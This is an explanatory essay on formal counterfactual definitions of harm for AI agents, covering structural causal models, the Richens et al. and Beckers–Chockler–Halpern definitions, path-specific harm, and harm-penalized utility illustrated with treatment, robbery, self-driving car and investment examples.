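# Formal counterfactual definitions of harm for harm-averse AI agents

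## Why an agent needs a definition of harm, and what the definitions are built from

A formal definition of harm is a mathematical rule for deciding whether an action harmed someone and, in some versions, how badly. Medicine and law have long relied on the informal notion. The Hippocratic oath binds doctors to do no harm, and a negligence claim in tort law requires showing that harm occurred. The formal versions are recent, and most of the interest in them comes from artificial intelligence. An AI agent is a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of some objective. If its designers want it to avoid harm, they have to decide what quantity it should keep low.

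Regulators have a similar need. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act. The Commission reported that the people it consulted thought it important to define the word. Beckers and colleagues added that autonomous systems, unlike people, have no informal understanding of harm to guide them. That was a fair description in 2022, but language models have since learned how people use the word. Fluent use still doesn't give an agent a number to put into its objective, or give a court something to check.

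### Two treatments with the same survival rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses a medical example to show why survival rates alone can't measure harm. Half of the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die from the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%.

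Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive in total. Treatment 2 has the same survival rate. The average treatment effect, meaning the survival rate with the treatment minus the survival rate without it, is therefore 30 percentage points for both. Richens and colleagues say that doctors nevertheless systematically favour treatment 1. They cite no survey, but the reasoning is easy to follow. Patients who die after treatment 1 would have died of their disease anyway, whereas those who die after treatment 2 are killed by the treatment, and some of them would have recovered without it.

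An agent that ranks treatments by survival rate has no reason to prefer either one, because both rates are 80%. A larger trial wouldn't help, since it would only estimate the same two rates more precisely. The doctors' preference depends on what would have happened to particular patients under a treatment they didn't get, and the agent needs a causal model to express that.

### Structural causal models, contexts and interventions

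A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that determine each variable's value from the values of some of the others and of certain background factors. The model doesn't explain the background factors, though it may assign them probabilities. In both papers, the equations must contain no loops, so that once the background factors have values, solving the equations in order gives exactly one value for every other variable.

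In the model that Richens and colleagues wrote for the two treatments, there are two ordinary variables, the treatment and the outcome, and three background factors that describe the patient. Half of all patients are robust to the disease, which means that they recover without help. Forty per cent are resistant to treatment 1. Twenty per cent are allergic to treatment 2. The three factors are independent of one another. The equation for the outcome then has three cases:

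- with no treatment, a patient recovers if robust;
- with treatment 1, a patient recovers if robust or not resistant;
- with treatment 2, a patient recovers if not allergic.

A context is one full setting of the background factors. Three yes-or-no factors make eight contexts, and multiplying the factors' probabilities gives the share of patients in each context.

| Robust | Resistant to treatment 1 | Allergic to treatment 2 | Share of patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
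|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | 24% | lives | lives | lives |
| yes | no | yes | 6% | lives | lives | dies |
| yes | yes | no | 16% | lives | lives | lives |
| yes | yes | yes | 4% | lives | lives | dies |
| no | no | no | 24% | dies | lives | lives |
| no | no | yes | 6% | dies | lives | dies |
| no | yes | no | 16% | dies | dies | lives |
| no | yes | yes | 4% | dies | dies | dies |

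Within a single row nothing is left to chance. All the uncertainty in the model is uncertainty about which row a patient belongs to.

An intervention forces a variable to take a chosen value. A model of ordinary practice would contain an equation for how the doctor chooses the treatment. Intervening replaces that equation with "treatment = 2" and leaves every other equation unchanged. The survival rate under the intervention is the sum of the shares of all rows in which the patient lives. For the treatment 2 column that is 24 + 16 + 24 + 16, or 80%, and the treatment 1 column has the same total. Intervening differs from observing when doctors choose treatments based on something that affects the outcome. If they tested for the allergy and gave treatment 2 only to patients without it, everyone who took it would survive, and their records would show a survival rate of 100% instead of the 80%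 under the intervention. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning treatments at random, so it estimates the column totals directly.

### Counterfactuals, and why outcome rates can't supply them

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened in the same context if some variable had taken a different value. Suppose a patient received treatment 2 and died, and we want to know whether they would have lived without treatment. The first step is to keep only the contexts consistent with the death, which are the four rows where the patient is allergic. The second is to replace the equation for the treatment with "no treatment". The third is to read off the outcome in those four rows: the patient lives in the two where they are robust and dies in the other two. Robustness and allergy are independent in this model, so the probability that the patient would have lived is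 one half.

The same calculation for a patient who died after treatment 1 leaves only the two rows in which the patient is resistant and not robust. The patient also dies without treatment in both rows, so the probability that they would have survived untreated is zero.

These probabilities come from reading across the rows of the table, but a trial estimates only the column totals. No patient both takes treatment 2 and goes without it, so nobody observes two entries of the same row, and the totals don't determine the rows. If the allergy occurred only among patients who aren't robust, and affected 40% of them, treatment 2 would still kill 20% of all patients and half of the untreated would still die, but everyone killed by treatment 2 would have died of the disease anyway. If the allergy instead affected 40% of robust patients and nobody else, the survival rates would be the same, but every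 patient who died after treatment 2 would have lived without it. The same trial results are therefore compatible with none, half or all of the patients who died after treatment 2 surviving without it.

To tell these cases apart, an agent needs to know the mechanism, for example from a blood test that shows who is robust and who is allergic. Richens and colleagues mostly assume that the agent already has the right causal model, which is a large assumption. When it fails, they calculate an upper bound on the harm instead.

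Counterfactuals also give the simplest notion of a cause. An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. For a robust, allergic patient, treatment 2 is a but-for cause of death. When nobody knows the patient's context, the corresponding quantity is the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the event, given that both occurred. In the model as Richens and colleagues wrote it, the probability of necessity is one half for deaths that follow treatment 2 and zero for deaths that follow treatment 1.

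### Utility and the counterfactual comparative account

Harm involves being worse off, so the model also needs a measure of how well off someone is. Decision theorists use utility, a number assigned to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a patient cares only about survival, recovery can have a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, and both treatments then have an expected utility of 0.8. An agent that maximizes expected utility is therefore indifferent between them, as is one that counts survivors.

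Richens and colleagues define harm using the utility of the person the action affects. The agent may have different aims or know nothing of that person's preferences. Beckers and colleagues usually use the affected person's utility too, but don't insist on it. For example, to judge whether a parent harms a child by refusing it ice cream, they think it may be better to use the parent's view of what is good for the child.

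Most of the philosophical debate about harm concerns the counterfactual comparative account, which can be stated in terms of utility and counterfactuals. It says that an act harms someone if and only if they would have been better off without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, says that an event is harmful overall for a person if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur. "Closest" means most similar to the actual world, and people can disagree about similarity. In a structural causal model, the equations determine the comparison world. It has the same context as the actual world and differs only in one equation and whatever follows from that change. Somebody still has to write the equations, and two people who disagree about which world is closest may well write different ones.

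### Three kinds of trouble

The account handles ordinary cases well. Breaking someone's leg harms them because they would have been better off with the leg intact. But *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (Klocksiem, 2012) already had to answer five serious objections. Two of them, preemption and failing to benefit, have shaped the formal work, as has a third problem about preventing something worse.

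Preemption occurs when one cause produces an effect that another cause would otherwise have produced. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a flaming cannonball hits his body, and the cannonball would have killed him had he still been alive. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so the account implies that the heart attack didn't harm him. The cannonball didn't harm him either, because he was already dead when it hit. This means that nothing harmed Batman even though he died, which can't be right. Preemption also occurs in the table above. A patient who is allergic and not robust dies of treatment 2 but would have died of the disease without it, so the treatment isn't a but-for cause of the death even though it killed the patient.

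The account also has the opposite problem of counting a failure to benefit someone as harm when most people would not. In one example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin but then decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him.

Some defenders accept that result. In Bradley's version, the Joker talks Batman out of the gift, and Hanna builds an argument on this detail. The Joker affected Robin only by getting Batman to change his mind, and both acts affected Robin in the same way, by depriving him of the clubs. So if the Joker's act was harmful, Batman's change of mind was harmful too, if only slightly. Hanna suspects that people resist this because they are more willing to call an act harmful when they also think it wrong. Klocksiem looks instead at what would really have happened. If a man buys a hat for a friend and then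 keeps it out of selfishness, he was probably never going to part with it, so the friend lost nothing by his change of mind.

I don't think either defence transfers easily to machines.

When an agent chooses among many actions, nearly every choice it makes leaves out an action that would have been better for somebody. The phrase "had it not done so" also has no definite meaning until someone specifies what the agent would have done instead.

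The remaining difficulty is an act that prevents something worse. A thief takes one dollar from Bob, which stops a more skilled thief from taking two. Bob ends up a dollar richer than he would have been, so the account implies that the first thief didn't harm him, and few people would agree. Beckers and colleagues give an example with higher stakes. A self-driving car detects a stationary car in its path and steers into the safety fence, which injures its driver, Bob, though less severely than the collision would have. The manufacturer can point out that Bob is better off than if the car had done nothing, but Bob believes he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him.

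### Bradley's proposal to give up on harm

Bradley concluded in *Doing Away with Harm* (2012) that moral philosophers should replace the notion of harm with better-behaved ones. He called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" in a passage that Beckers and colleagues quote. He thought the counterexamples to the comparative account looked fatal, and singled out preemption and failing to benefit as very serious. No rival account had won much support.

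The main rival to the counterfactual account of harm is the causal account, on which an event harms someone if it causes them to be in a bad state. Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm* describes problems with different definitions of "bad state". If it means a state that is bad in itself, then painless killing is harmless, because being dead is not usually considered bad in itself. If it means being worse off than before, then a mother who drugs her recovering child so that he stays exactly as ill as he was does him no harm.

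Most philosophers of harm have kept working on the concept despite these objections. *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025) examines the arguments for dropping it and finds none of them good. Olson and Witt's *Harm and personal identity* (2026) is a chapter in a forthcoming Oxford University Press handbook on the philosophy of harm. Philosophers are also still proposing new theories in response to the old objections. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* revises the comparative account so that only some of the alternatives to an act bear on whether it was harmful. Johansson and Risberg propose the much simpler theory that to harm someone is to adversely affect their well-being. They don't analyze "adversely affect" and rely on the reader's grasp of it. That may be enough for moral philosophy, but it gives a programmer little to implement.

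The two groups that developed the formal definitions replied differently to Bradley: they thought much of the mess came from the tools philosophers had used. Beckers and colleagues observe that philosophers kept using "causes" in their definitions of harm without defining it, and that none of them used causal models. Researchers who study causation already knew about preemption. It had long ago convinced them that an event can cause an outcome without being a but-for cause of it, and they had built definitions of causation to handle such cases. Richens and colleagues noticed the same overlap and believed they were the first to point out that the cases troubling theorists of harm were already known from the study of causation. A talk by Richens, which a member of Beckers's group attended, first prompted that group to look carefully at harm.

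A better treatment of causation helps with the heart attack and cannonball examples. It helps less with the golf clubs, where Batman's decision is clearly the reason Robin has none. The dispute there is over whether Robin had any claim to the clubs, which the causal equations don't settle. Both groups therefore add a baseline to measure harm against. Richens and colleagues compare the agent's action with a default action, while Beckers and colleagues ask whether the act caused an outcome below a default level of utility. Neither group claims that the mathematics determines the baseline or the choice of variables. Beckers and colleagues say outright that a causal model doesn't by itself determine a unique verdict on whether harm occurred. They claim that people can't properly argue about whether it did until they have made the causal structure explicit. For the self-driving car, that means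 deciding whether "alert the driver" was one of the car's options.

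## Harm as a loss compared with a default action

Richens and colleagues measure harm by comparing how well off a person is with how well off they would have been if the agent had taken a default action instead. The default might be doing nothing, giving a placebo or following a clinical guideline. Whoever asks about harm has to specify the default, and people disagree about how to choose it.

### The definition in symbols and in words

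Suppose an agent took action *a* in circumstances *x*, and the outcome was *y*. The circumstances are facts that the action can't influence, such as a patient's medical history. Let *ā* be the default action and *U* the utility of the person affected, which may depend on the action and the circumstances as well as the outcome. The harm, according to Definition 3 of *Counterfactual harm*, is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

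The sum runs over every outcome y′ that the default action could have produced. P(y′ | a, x, y) is the probability that the default would have produced y′, given what actually happened. For continuous outcomes, an integral replaces the sum. Harm is therefore the expected amount by which a person's actual utility falls short of what it would have been under the default action, with every gain counted as zero.

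The formula uses a counterfactual probability, so it compares a patient who died with the same patient under the default action, not with the average untreated patient.

In the example of the two treatments, the default is no treatment, and utility is 1 for survival and 0 for death. A patient who died after treatment 2 would have had a 50% chance of surviving untreated, so the harm is ½ × 1 = 0.5. A patient who died after treatment 1 would certainly have died untreated, so the harm is 0. The harm is also 0 for everyone who survived, because no outcome is better than survival.

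An agent that is still choosing a treatment doesn't know the outcome yet. It can average the harm over the outcomes that the treatment might bring:

E[h | a, x] = Σ P(y | a, x) × h(a, x, y)

One patient in five dies after either treatment, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for treatment 2 and 0.2 × 0 = 0 for treatment 1. The table of eight contexts gives the same values more directly, since expected harm is the share of patients who live without treatment but die with it. For treatment 2, these are the patients who are both robust and allergic (6% + 4% = 10%). For treatment 1, the table has no such patients.

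In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) get the same two figures when they apply this definition. However, they object to using no treatment as the default, and their own method gives different figures.

Any action causes zero harm compared with itself, because the same action in the same context produces the same outcome. The default action therefore always causes zero harm, however badly it turns out. Richens and colleagues regard this as trivial, like the fact that a drug has no treatment effect compared with itself.

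### Why the cut-off comes before the averaging

The formula applies the "max" to each patient before averaging, so one patient's gain can't offset another patient's loss. If the agent averaged first, both treatments would count as harmless. The average utility is 0.5 without treatment and 0.8 with either treatment, so the shortfall would be 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, which the "max" would turn into zero. The patients whom treatment 2 saves would cancel out the patients whom it kills.

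The order of averaging also matters for a single patient whose context is uncertain. Suppose a treatment leaves a patient in chronic pain, with a utility of 0.5. Given everything the doctors know, the patient would have had an even chance of full recovery (utility 1) or death (utility 0) without treatment. The average untreated utility is 0.5, the same as the patient's actual utility, so averaging before comparing would give no harm. Definition 3 gives ½ × 0.5 = 0.25, because there is an even chance that the treatment lowered the patient's utility by 0.5. The formula leaves out the equal chance that the treatment raised it by 0.5.

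When the cut-off is applied inside the expectation, separate survival rates for each action are not enough to calculate expected harm. With the same trial results, the expected harm of treatment 2 could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, depending on which patients have the allergy.

Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent without a causal model use an upper bound on harm. With two possible outcomes, the share of patients whom a treatment kills but who would otherwise have lived is at most the smaller of the share who die after treatment and the share who survive untreated. An agent that uses this bound never underestimates harm. But the bound for treatment 2 is 0.2, the smaller of 0.2 and 0.5, and the bound for treatment 1 is also 0.2. An agent with only this bound therefore couldn't tell the two treatments apart, which was the original problem.

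### Benefit minus harm

Richens and colleagues define benefit by swapping the two utilities inside the "max" in the definition of harm. Benefit is thus the expected gain over the default, with losses counted as zero. Treatment 1 benefits patients who are neither robust nor resistant (24% + 6%), and Treatment 2 benefits those who are neither robust nor allergic (24% + 16%).

| | Survival rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Benefit minus harm |
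|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

For both treatments, benefit minus harm equals the improvement in the survival rate. This isn't a coincidence of the numbers. Theorem 1 of *Counterfactual harm* is

E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x] = E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x]

where *b* stands for benefit. The proof is short. Pick any context, and let *u* be the person's utility in it after the agent's action and *v* their utility after the default. If *u* is larger, the benefit is u − v and the harm is zero. If *v* is larger, the benefit is zero and the harm is v − u. Either way, benefit minus harm is u − v. Averaging this over all contexts gives the average of *u* minus the average of *v*, which is the right-hand side.

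Richens and colleagues assume throughout that no unobserved factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome. The averaging relies on this assumption. Without it, the people who receive the action might differ from the people for whom the agent calculated the expected utility of the default.

When the only outcomes are recovery and death, the theorem reduces to an identity that Beckers and colleagues point out in a debate among statisticians. The recovery rate with treatment minus the rate without it equals the probability of benefit minus the probability of harm. A trial is enough to estimate the difference in recovery rates, but estimating either probability separately requires a causal model.

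In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) study utilities that depend on the outcomes of all the available actions, including those not taken. They find that data on each action's outcomes can determine the expected value of such a utility only if it is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each involve the outcome of one action. Benefit minus harm is additive because it equals *u* − *v*, but harm alone is not, because the cut-off depends on *u* and *v* together.

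The theorem also explains why an agent that maximizes expected utility is indifferent to harm. The expected utility of the default is the same whatever the agent does, so ranking actions by expected utility is equivalent to ranking them by expected benefit minus expected harm. If one action has *K* more expected benefit than another and *K* more expected harm, the agent has no preference between them. Treatment 2 differs from treatment 1 in this way, with *K* = 0.1. A drug that saved everyone who would have died untreated, but killed two fifths of those who would have recovered, would have a benefit of 0.5 and a harm of 0.2. With this drug 80% of patients would survive, so the agent would be indifferent between it and treatment 1.

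"Indifferent" is slightly misleading, because the agent does count losses, but it gives a unit of harm the same weight as a unit of missed benefit. Changing the default adds the same constant to every action's score, so the agent would rank the actions in the same order under any default. The default affects behaviour only when the agent gives harm extra weight, as the harm-averse agents of Richens and colleagues do.

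### Harm along some causal paths only

Definition 3 has no answer to preemption. In the version of the problem that Richens and colleagues use, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, and if she hadn't, Eve would have robbed him a moment later. Their model has three variables, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether Alice robs Bob (*A*), whether Eve robs him (*E*) and whether Bob has his clubs (*B*). It has two equations:

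- E = 1 − A, so Eve robs Bob exactly when Alice doesn't;
- B = 1 if A and E are both 0, and otherwise B = 0.

Bob's utility equals *B*. Alice robbed him, so he has no clubs and a utility of 0. If she had taken the default action of not robbing him, Eve would have robbed him instead, and his utility would still have been 0. The harm relative to this default is therefore zero, although most people would say that Alice harmed Bob by taking his clubs.

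Definition 9, in an appendix to the paper, deals with this by letting the default action take effect along only some causal paths. Alice's action can affect Bob's clubs either directly or by changing what Eve does. The harm she did directly is calculated as follows.

1. Solve the equations for what actually happened: A = 1, E = 0, B = 0.
2. Choose the causal links through which the default may take effect. Here the link from Alice to Eve stays out.
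3. Rewrite the equations so that each variable responds to the default through the chosen links only, and receives the actual values through the others. Eve's equation still receives A = 1, so E stays at 0.
4. Set Alice's action to the default, A = 0, and solve the rewritten equations. Neither woman robs Bob, so B = 1.
5. Subtract Bob's actual utility from his utility in step 4, and count a negative result as zero. The harm is 1 − 0 = 1.

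When the context is uncertain, the agent carries out these steps for each context that fits the facts and averages the results, as in Definition 3.

| | Alice robs Bob | Eve robs Bob | Bob has his clubs | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | yes | no | no | |
| Default, all paths | no | yes | no | 0 |
| Default, path through Eve excluded | no | no | yes | 1 |

Richens and colleagues call the result total harm if it includes every path, and direct harm if it includes only the direct link from action to outcome. Indirect harm includes only the paths through some intermediate variable. The direct and indirect parts need not add up to the total. In the robbery, the direct harm is 1 and the total harm is 0, so the parts would add up only with an indirect benefit of 1, but the indirect harm and benefit are both zero. If the default takes effect only through Eve, both women rob Bob, and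 adding Eve's robbery to Alice's changes nothing because either one is enough to deprive him of the clubs.

The situation used for comparison in the bottom row of the table can't arise in the original model, because Eve robs Bob whenever Alice doesn't. Direct harm is therefore a poor guide to whether Bob would have been better off if Alice had stayed at home. It measures the effect of her robbery on Bob, given that Eve did not in fact rob him.

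*Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) splits the share of people whom a treatment makes worse off into a direct part and a part that runs through an intermediate variable, and shows how to estimate bounds on each. It claims to be the first study of path-specific harm, although Definition 9 dates from 2022.

### One causal structure, two verdicts

Richens and colleagues discuss a pair of cases that make it hard to choose between the two measures of harm.

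One case is the small theft described earlier, in which Alice takes one of Bob's two dollars in a market and so stops Eve, a better thief, from taking both.

In the other, Eve has captured Bob and is going to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop her and has no clear shot at Eve, but she can shoot Bob. She does, and he dies painlessly.

Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the market. Richens and colleagues take it from the philosophical literature that, intuitively, she didn't harm him by shooting him. Yet they use the same causal model for both cases and change only the labels. Bob's outcome is 2 if nobody acts, 1 if Alice acts, and 0 if Eve does. Eve acts if she is present and Alice hasn't already acted. In the market, the numbers are the dollars Bob has left. In the shooting, they stand for survival, a painless death and death by torture, respectively.

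Alice acted, so Bob's actual utility is 1. If she had done nothing, Eve would have acted and his utility would have been 0. The total harm is therefore max{0, 0 − 1} = 0, and the benefit is 1. To calculate the direct harm, we exclude the link from Alice's act to Eve's. Eve then does nothing, as she actually did, so Bob's utility without Alice's act is 2. The direct harm is 2 − 1 = 1.

| | Utility as things happened | Utility under the default, all paths | Utility under the default, Eve's behaviour held fixed | Total harm | Direct harm |
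|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller theft | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Mercy shot | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Total harm is zero in both cases and direct harm is positive in both. A rule that always used total harm would therefore imply that the thief did no harm, and one that always used direct harm would imply that the shooter did. Survival is surely worth much more than one step above a painless death, but more realistic utilities wouldn't change these results as long as the three outcomes stayed in the same order.

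Richens and colleagues therefore choose between direct and total harm case by case. They use direct harm for the theft, because taking Bob's dollar cost him a dollar whatever Eve would have done. They use total harm for the shooting, because Alice fired in order to change what Eve would do to Bob. They add that the shot was still directly harmful, and that whether Alice harmed Bob depends on which kind of harm is meant. They also cite psychological research in which people attributed harm more readily to an agent who caused it directly than to one who caused it as a side effect.

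They treat the two cases differently because of Alice's purpose. She shot Bob to spare him, whereas she robbed him to get his money before Eve did. The model has no variable for her purpose, so the model alone can't determine the choice of paths. It also isn't obvious that purpose should affect whether Bob suffered harm. One could equally say that Alice harmed him in both cases but was justified only in shooting him.

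### Who chooses the paths?

Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues never explain how to choose the paths. They note that well-chosen paths let one hold variables at their actual values, as in the Halpern-Pearl definition of causation, and so reach the same verdicts in the preemption examples. They doubt that this always works, but their more serious complaint is that the choice gives a modeller "a significant extra degree of freedom to tailor the results obtained". If paths are used, they want a principled way of choosing them.

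The choice of which facts to hold fixed can change the calculated harm, as the example of the self-driving car that steers into a safety fence shows. In Beckers and colleagues' model, Bob's utility is 1 if he is uninjured, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car ahead. Suppose the default is that the car doesn't intervene. It then hits the stationary car and Bob's utility is 0, so the total harm of steering into the fence is zero. If we instead hold fixed the fact that the car never hit the stationary one, Bob is uninjured under the default, and the harm is 0.5. The manufacturer and Bob's lawyer would presumably disagree about which calculation to use. Larger models allow more choices, and with ten intermediate variables there are 1,024 ways to decide which to hold fixed.

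Richens and colleagues reply that the paths are part of the question. Their *harm query* consists of a causal model, a utility function, a default and, optionally, a set of paths. Someone studying a treatment's effects must make similar choices, because the definition of a treatment effect doesn't determine the comparison treatment or the paths of interest. Statisticians have long worked with such effects. For example, *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) gives conditions under which experiments can identify the natural direct effect, which is the effect a treatment has when an intermediate variable stays at the value it would have had without the change in treatment.

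They illustrate the reply with a badly designed trial in which the untreated patients receive extra care. We should include the path through the extra care if we want to know how much better off the treated patients were overall, because they missed out on that care, but exclude it if we want to know how good the drug is. Both numbers are correct, and nobody considers the definition of a treatment effect flawed for allowing both.

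The analogy answers the charge that the definition is incomplete, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of tailoring. A researcher can report both effects and explain how they differ, but a court has to decide whether the manufacturer harmed Bob, so it needs a reason to prefer one calculation, and that reason can't depend on who is asking. Richens and colleagues recommend excluding paths that run through other agents' actions when measuring the harm intrinsic to an act such as robbery. This rule would have far-reaching consequences for an agent that works through helpers. It doesn't settle the car case, where no other agent acts between the steering and the injury, and Richens and colleagues don't apply it themselves in the mercy shot case.

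Choosing case by case is also harder for an AI agent than for a philosopher, who can pick a measure after seeing how the case turns out. The agent has to calculate expected harm before it acts, so someone must choose the paths, or a rule for choosing them, in advance. Richens and colleagues mention a possible compromise in which an agent would include several kinds of path but weight them differently, for example by being more averse to harm it does directly than to harm that comes through other agents' actions. The designer would then have to choose the weights.

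## Agents that weigh harm more heavily than benefit

An agent that maximizes expected utility will cause a unit of harm whenever doing so brings slightly more than a unit of benefit. To make an agent more reluctant, Richens and colleagues subtract a multiple of the harm from the utility. They call the result harm-penalized utility (Definition 4 in their paper):

V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ × h(a, x, y)

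Here *h* is counterfactual harm relative to the default action, and λ is the agent's harm aversion. An agent with λ = 0 is indifferent to harm, one with a positive λ is harm-averse, and one with a negative λ would give up utility to cause more harm.

The number λ sets an exchange rate. By Theorem 1, expected harm-penalized utility is

E[V | a, x] = E[U | ā, x] + E[b | a, x] − (1 + λ) × E[h | a, x]

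The first term is the same for every action, so the agent compares actions by their benefit minus 1 + λ times their harm. It will cause one more unit of harm only if it expects more than 1 + λ units of extra benefit.

In the example of the two treatments, treatment 1 scores 0.8 whatever λ is, and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ breaks the tie in favour of treatment 1. The size of λ matters more when treatment 2 is the only one available, because it determines how many people the treatment must save for each person it kills before the agent will use it. The expected benefit of treatment 2 is four times its expected harm, so the agent uses it only if λ is below 3. An agent with λ = 5 would leave everyone untreated, and survival would be 50% instead of 80%.

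But the preference for treatment 1 depends on the default. If treatment 2 were the default, treatment 1 would have an expected harm of 0.16, because 16% of patients die after treatment 1 but would have lived with treatment 2. Treatment 2 would have no expected harm, and the same harm-averse agent would prefer it.

### The investment assistant

Richens and colleagues use a financial example to show how harm aversion differs from ordinary caution about risk. Alice has put $80 into the stock market. Her return follows a normal distribution with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100, which leaves about a 16% chance that it is negative. She asks an AI assistant to manage the investment, and it finds three things it could do:

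- multiply the investment by any number K from 0 to 20, which multiplies the return by K;
- make a clever trade that adds $10 to the return for certain;
- cancel the investment and give Alice back her $80.

The default is to leave the investment alone (K = 1), and Alice's utility is her return in dollars. Definition 3 then gives the expected harm of each option.

| Option | Expected return | Standard deviation | Expected harm |
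|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Multiply by 20 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $158 |
| Add $10 | $110 | $100 | $0 |
| Cancel | $80 | $0 | $51 |

Multiplying Alice's return by 20 harms her only when the return would have been negative, for example by turning a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. Cancelling has a substantial expected harm despite looking safe, because her investment would have returned more than $80 about 58% of the time.

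An agent that maximizes the expected return multiplies by 20.

The second agent is risk-averse in the standard sense of portfolio theory: it maximizes the expected return minus a weight *w* times the variance. For very small *w* it also multiplies by 20. As *w* grows, the best multiplier shrinks as 1/(200*w*), reaching 1.6 at *w* = 0.003125. Beyond that point the agent cancels the investment. It never takes the free $10. Some multiplier scores higher than that trade at weights below about 0.0032, and cancelling scores higher at weights above 0.003. The trade scores badly because it leaves Alice's original market risk in place. At *w* = 0.003125 the agent deducts about $31 for that risk, which it did not create.

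The harm-averse agent maximizes the expected return minus λ times the expected harm. Multiplying brings $13 of benefit for every $1 of harm, so the agent prefers it to leaving the investment alone as long as 1 + λ is below 13, meaning λ is below 12. The $10 trade improves on the default without any harm, so the agent switches to it slightly before that point, once λ exceeds about 11.9. The agent never cancels, because cancelling has a lower expected return and more harm than the trade.

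The agent makes this switch all at once. With λ = 11 it requires twelve dollars of benefit for each dollar of harm, yet it still multiplies Alice's investment by 20, which most people would call reckless. It does so because benefit and harm both grow in proportion to the multiplier, so if a small gamble is worth taking, a gamble nineteen times as large is too. Harm aversion therefore doesn't replace risk aversion. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a harm-averse agent can still handle risk badly, and a designer who wanted to protect Alice from large losses would have to build that protection into her utility function.

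### Objectives that depend only on what happened

A designer could repair the second agent by giving it a bonus for making the $10 trade. Richens and colleagues accept that this would work if the designer knew about the trade in advance. Their Theorems 2 to 4 concern whether such a repair can still work when the environment changes.

They call an objective *factual* if it is the expected value of some score J(a, x, y), which depends on the action, the circumstances and the outcome that actually followed. Expected utility is factual, and so are the rewards that reinforcement learning agents usually maximize, including scores learned from human feedback. Harm-penalized utility isn't, because calculating it requires knowing what would have happened under the default. (Variance isn't the average of a fixed score, so the risk-averse objective doesn't strictly fit the definition. The argument below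 covers it anyway, since it applies to any objective that depends only on the probabilities of outcomes.)

An action is *strictly harmful* if another available action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful when treatment 1 is available. An objective is strictly harmful in an environment if some policy that maximizes it sometimes takes a strictly harmful action.

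Theorems 3 and 4 also require outcome dependence. A set of actions meets this condition if, for any two of them, the best outcome of each is better than the worst outcome of the other. Without it, one action could be better than another however things turned out, and the agent would have nothing to learn.

- **Theorem 2.** For any λ above zero, harm-penalized utility is not strictly harmful in any environment, with any utility function and any default.
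- **Theorem 3.** If the person's utility is outcome dependent for the default and one other action, there is a shift in outcomes after which maximizing expected utility is strictly harmful.
- **Theorem 4.** If it is outcome dependent for the default and two other actions, then for every factual objective there is a shift in outcomes after which that objective is strictly harmful.

A shift in outcomes is a change in how the outcome depends on the action, the circumstances and the background factors. The agent may retrain without limit in the new environment, but its objective stays the same.

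Theorem 2 holds because the agent maximizes harm-penalized utility. If another action had at least as much expected utility and less expected harm than the chosen one, its harm-penalized utility would be higher, so the agent would have chosen it instead.

The idea behind Theorem 4 is that two worlds can have the same outcome rates but different amounts of harm. World A is the original two-treatment example. In world B, treatment 1 instead works like the drug described earlier, which kills two fifths of robust patients and saves everyone else.

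| | Survival rate in both worlds | Expected harm in world A | Expected harm in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0 | 0.2 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A designer who notices that treatment 2 does harm in world A might score deaths after treatment 2 as worse than deaths after treatment 1. The agent then correctly picks treatment 1. It also picks treatment 1 in world B, because the survival rates, and therefore the average scores, are the same as in world A. But in world B treatment 1 does twice as much harm as treatment 2, for no extra benefit. If the designer favoured treatment 2 instead, the agent would choose correctly in world B and wrongly in world A. Retraining doesn't help, since the agent would see the same data in either world.

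The published proof is more general. It starts from a world in which a person's outcomes under different actions are independent, and changes only how one action's outcome relates to the default action's. This raises or lowers the harm of that action but leaves every outcome rate the same.

### How much the theorems establish

Theorem 3 is weaker than it sounds because it depends on exact ties in expected utility, which are rare in practice. An action that maximizes expected utility can be strictly harmful only if another action has the same expected utility, and the proof constructs such a tie between the default action and another. The more common problem is an agent that accepts much more harm for a tiny gain in utility, which the definition of a strictly harmful action doesn't cover.

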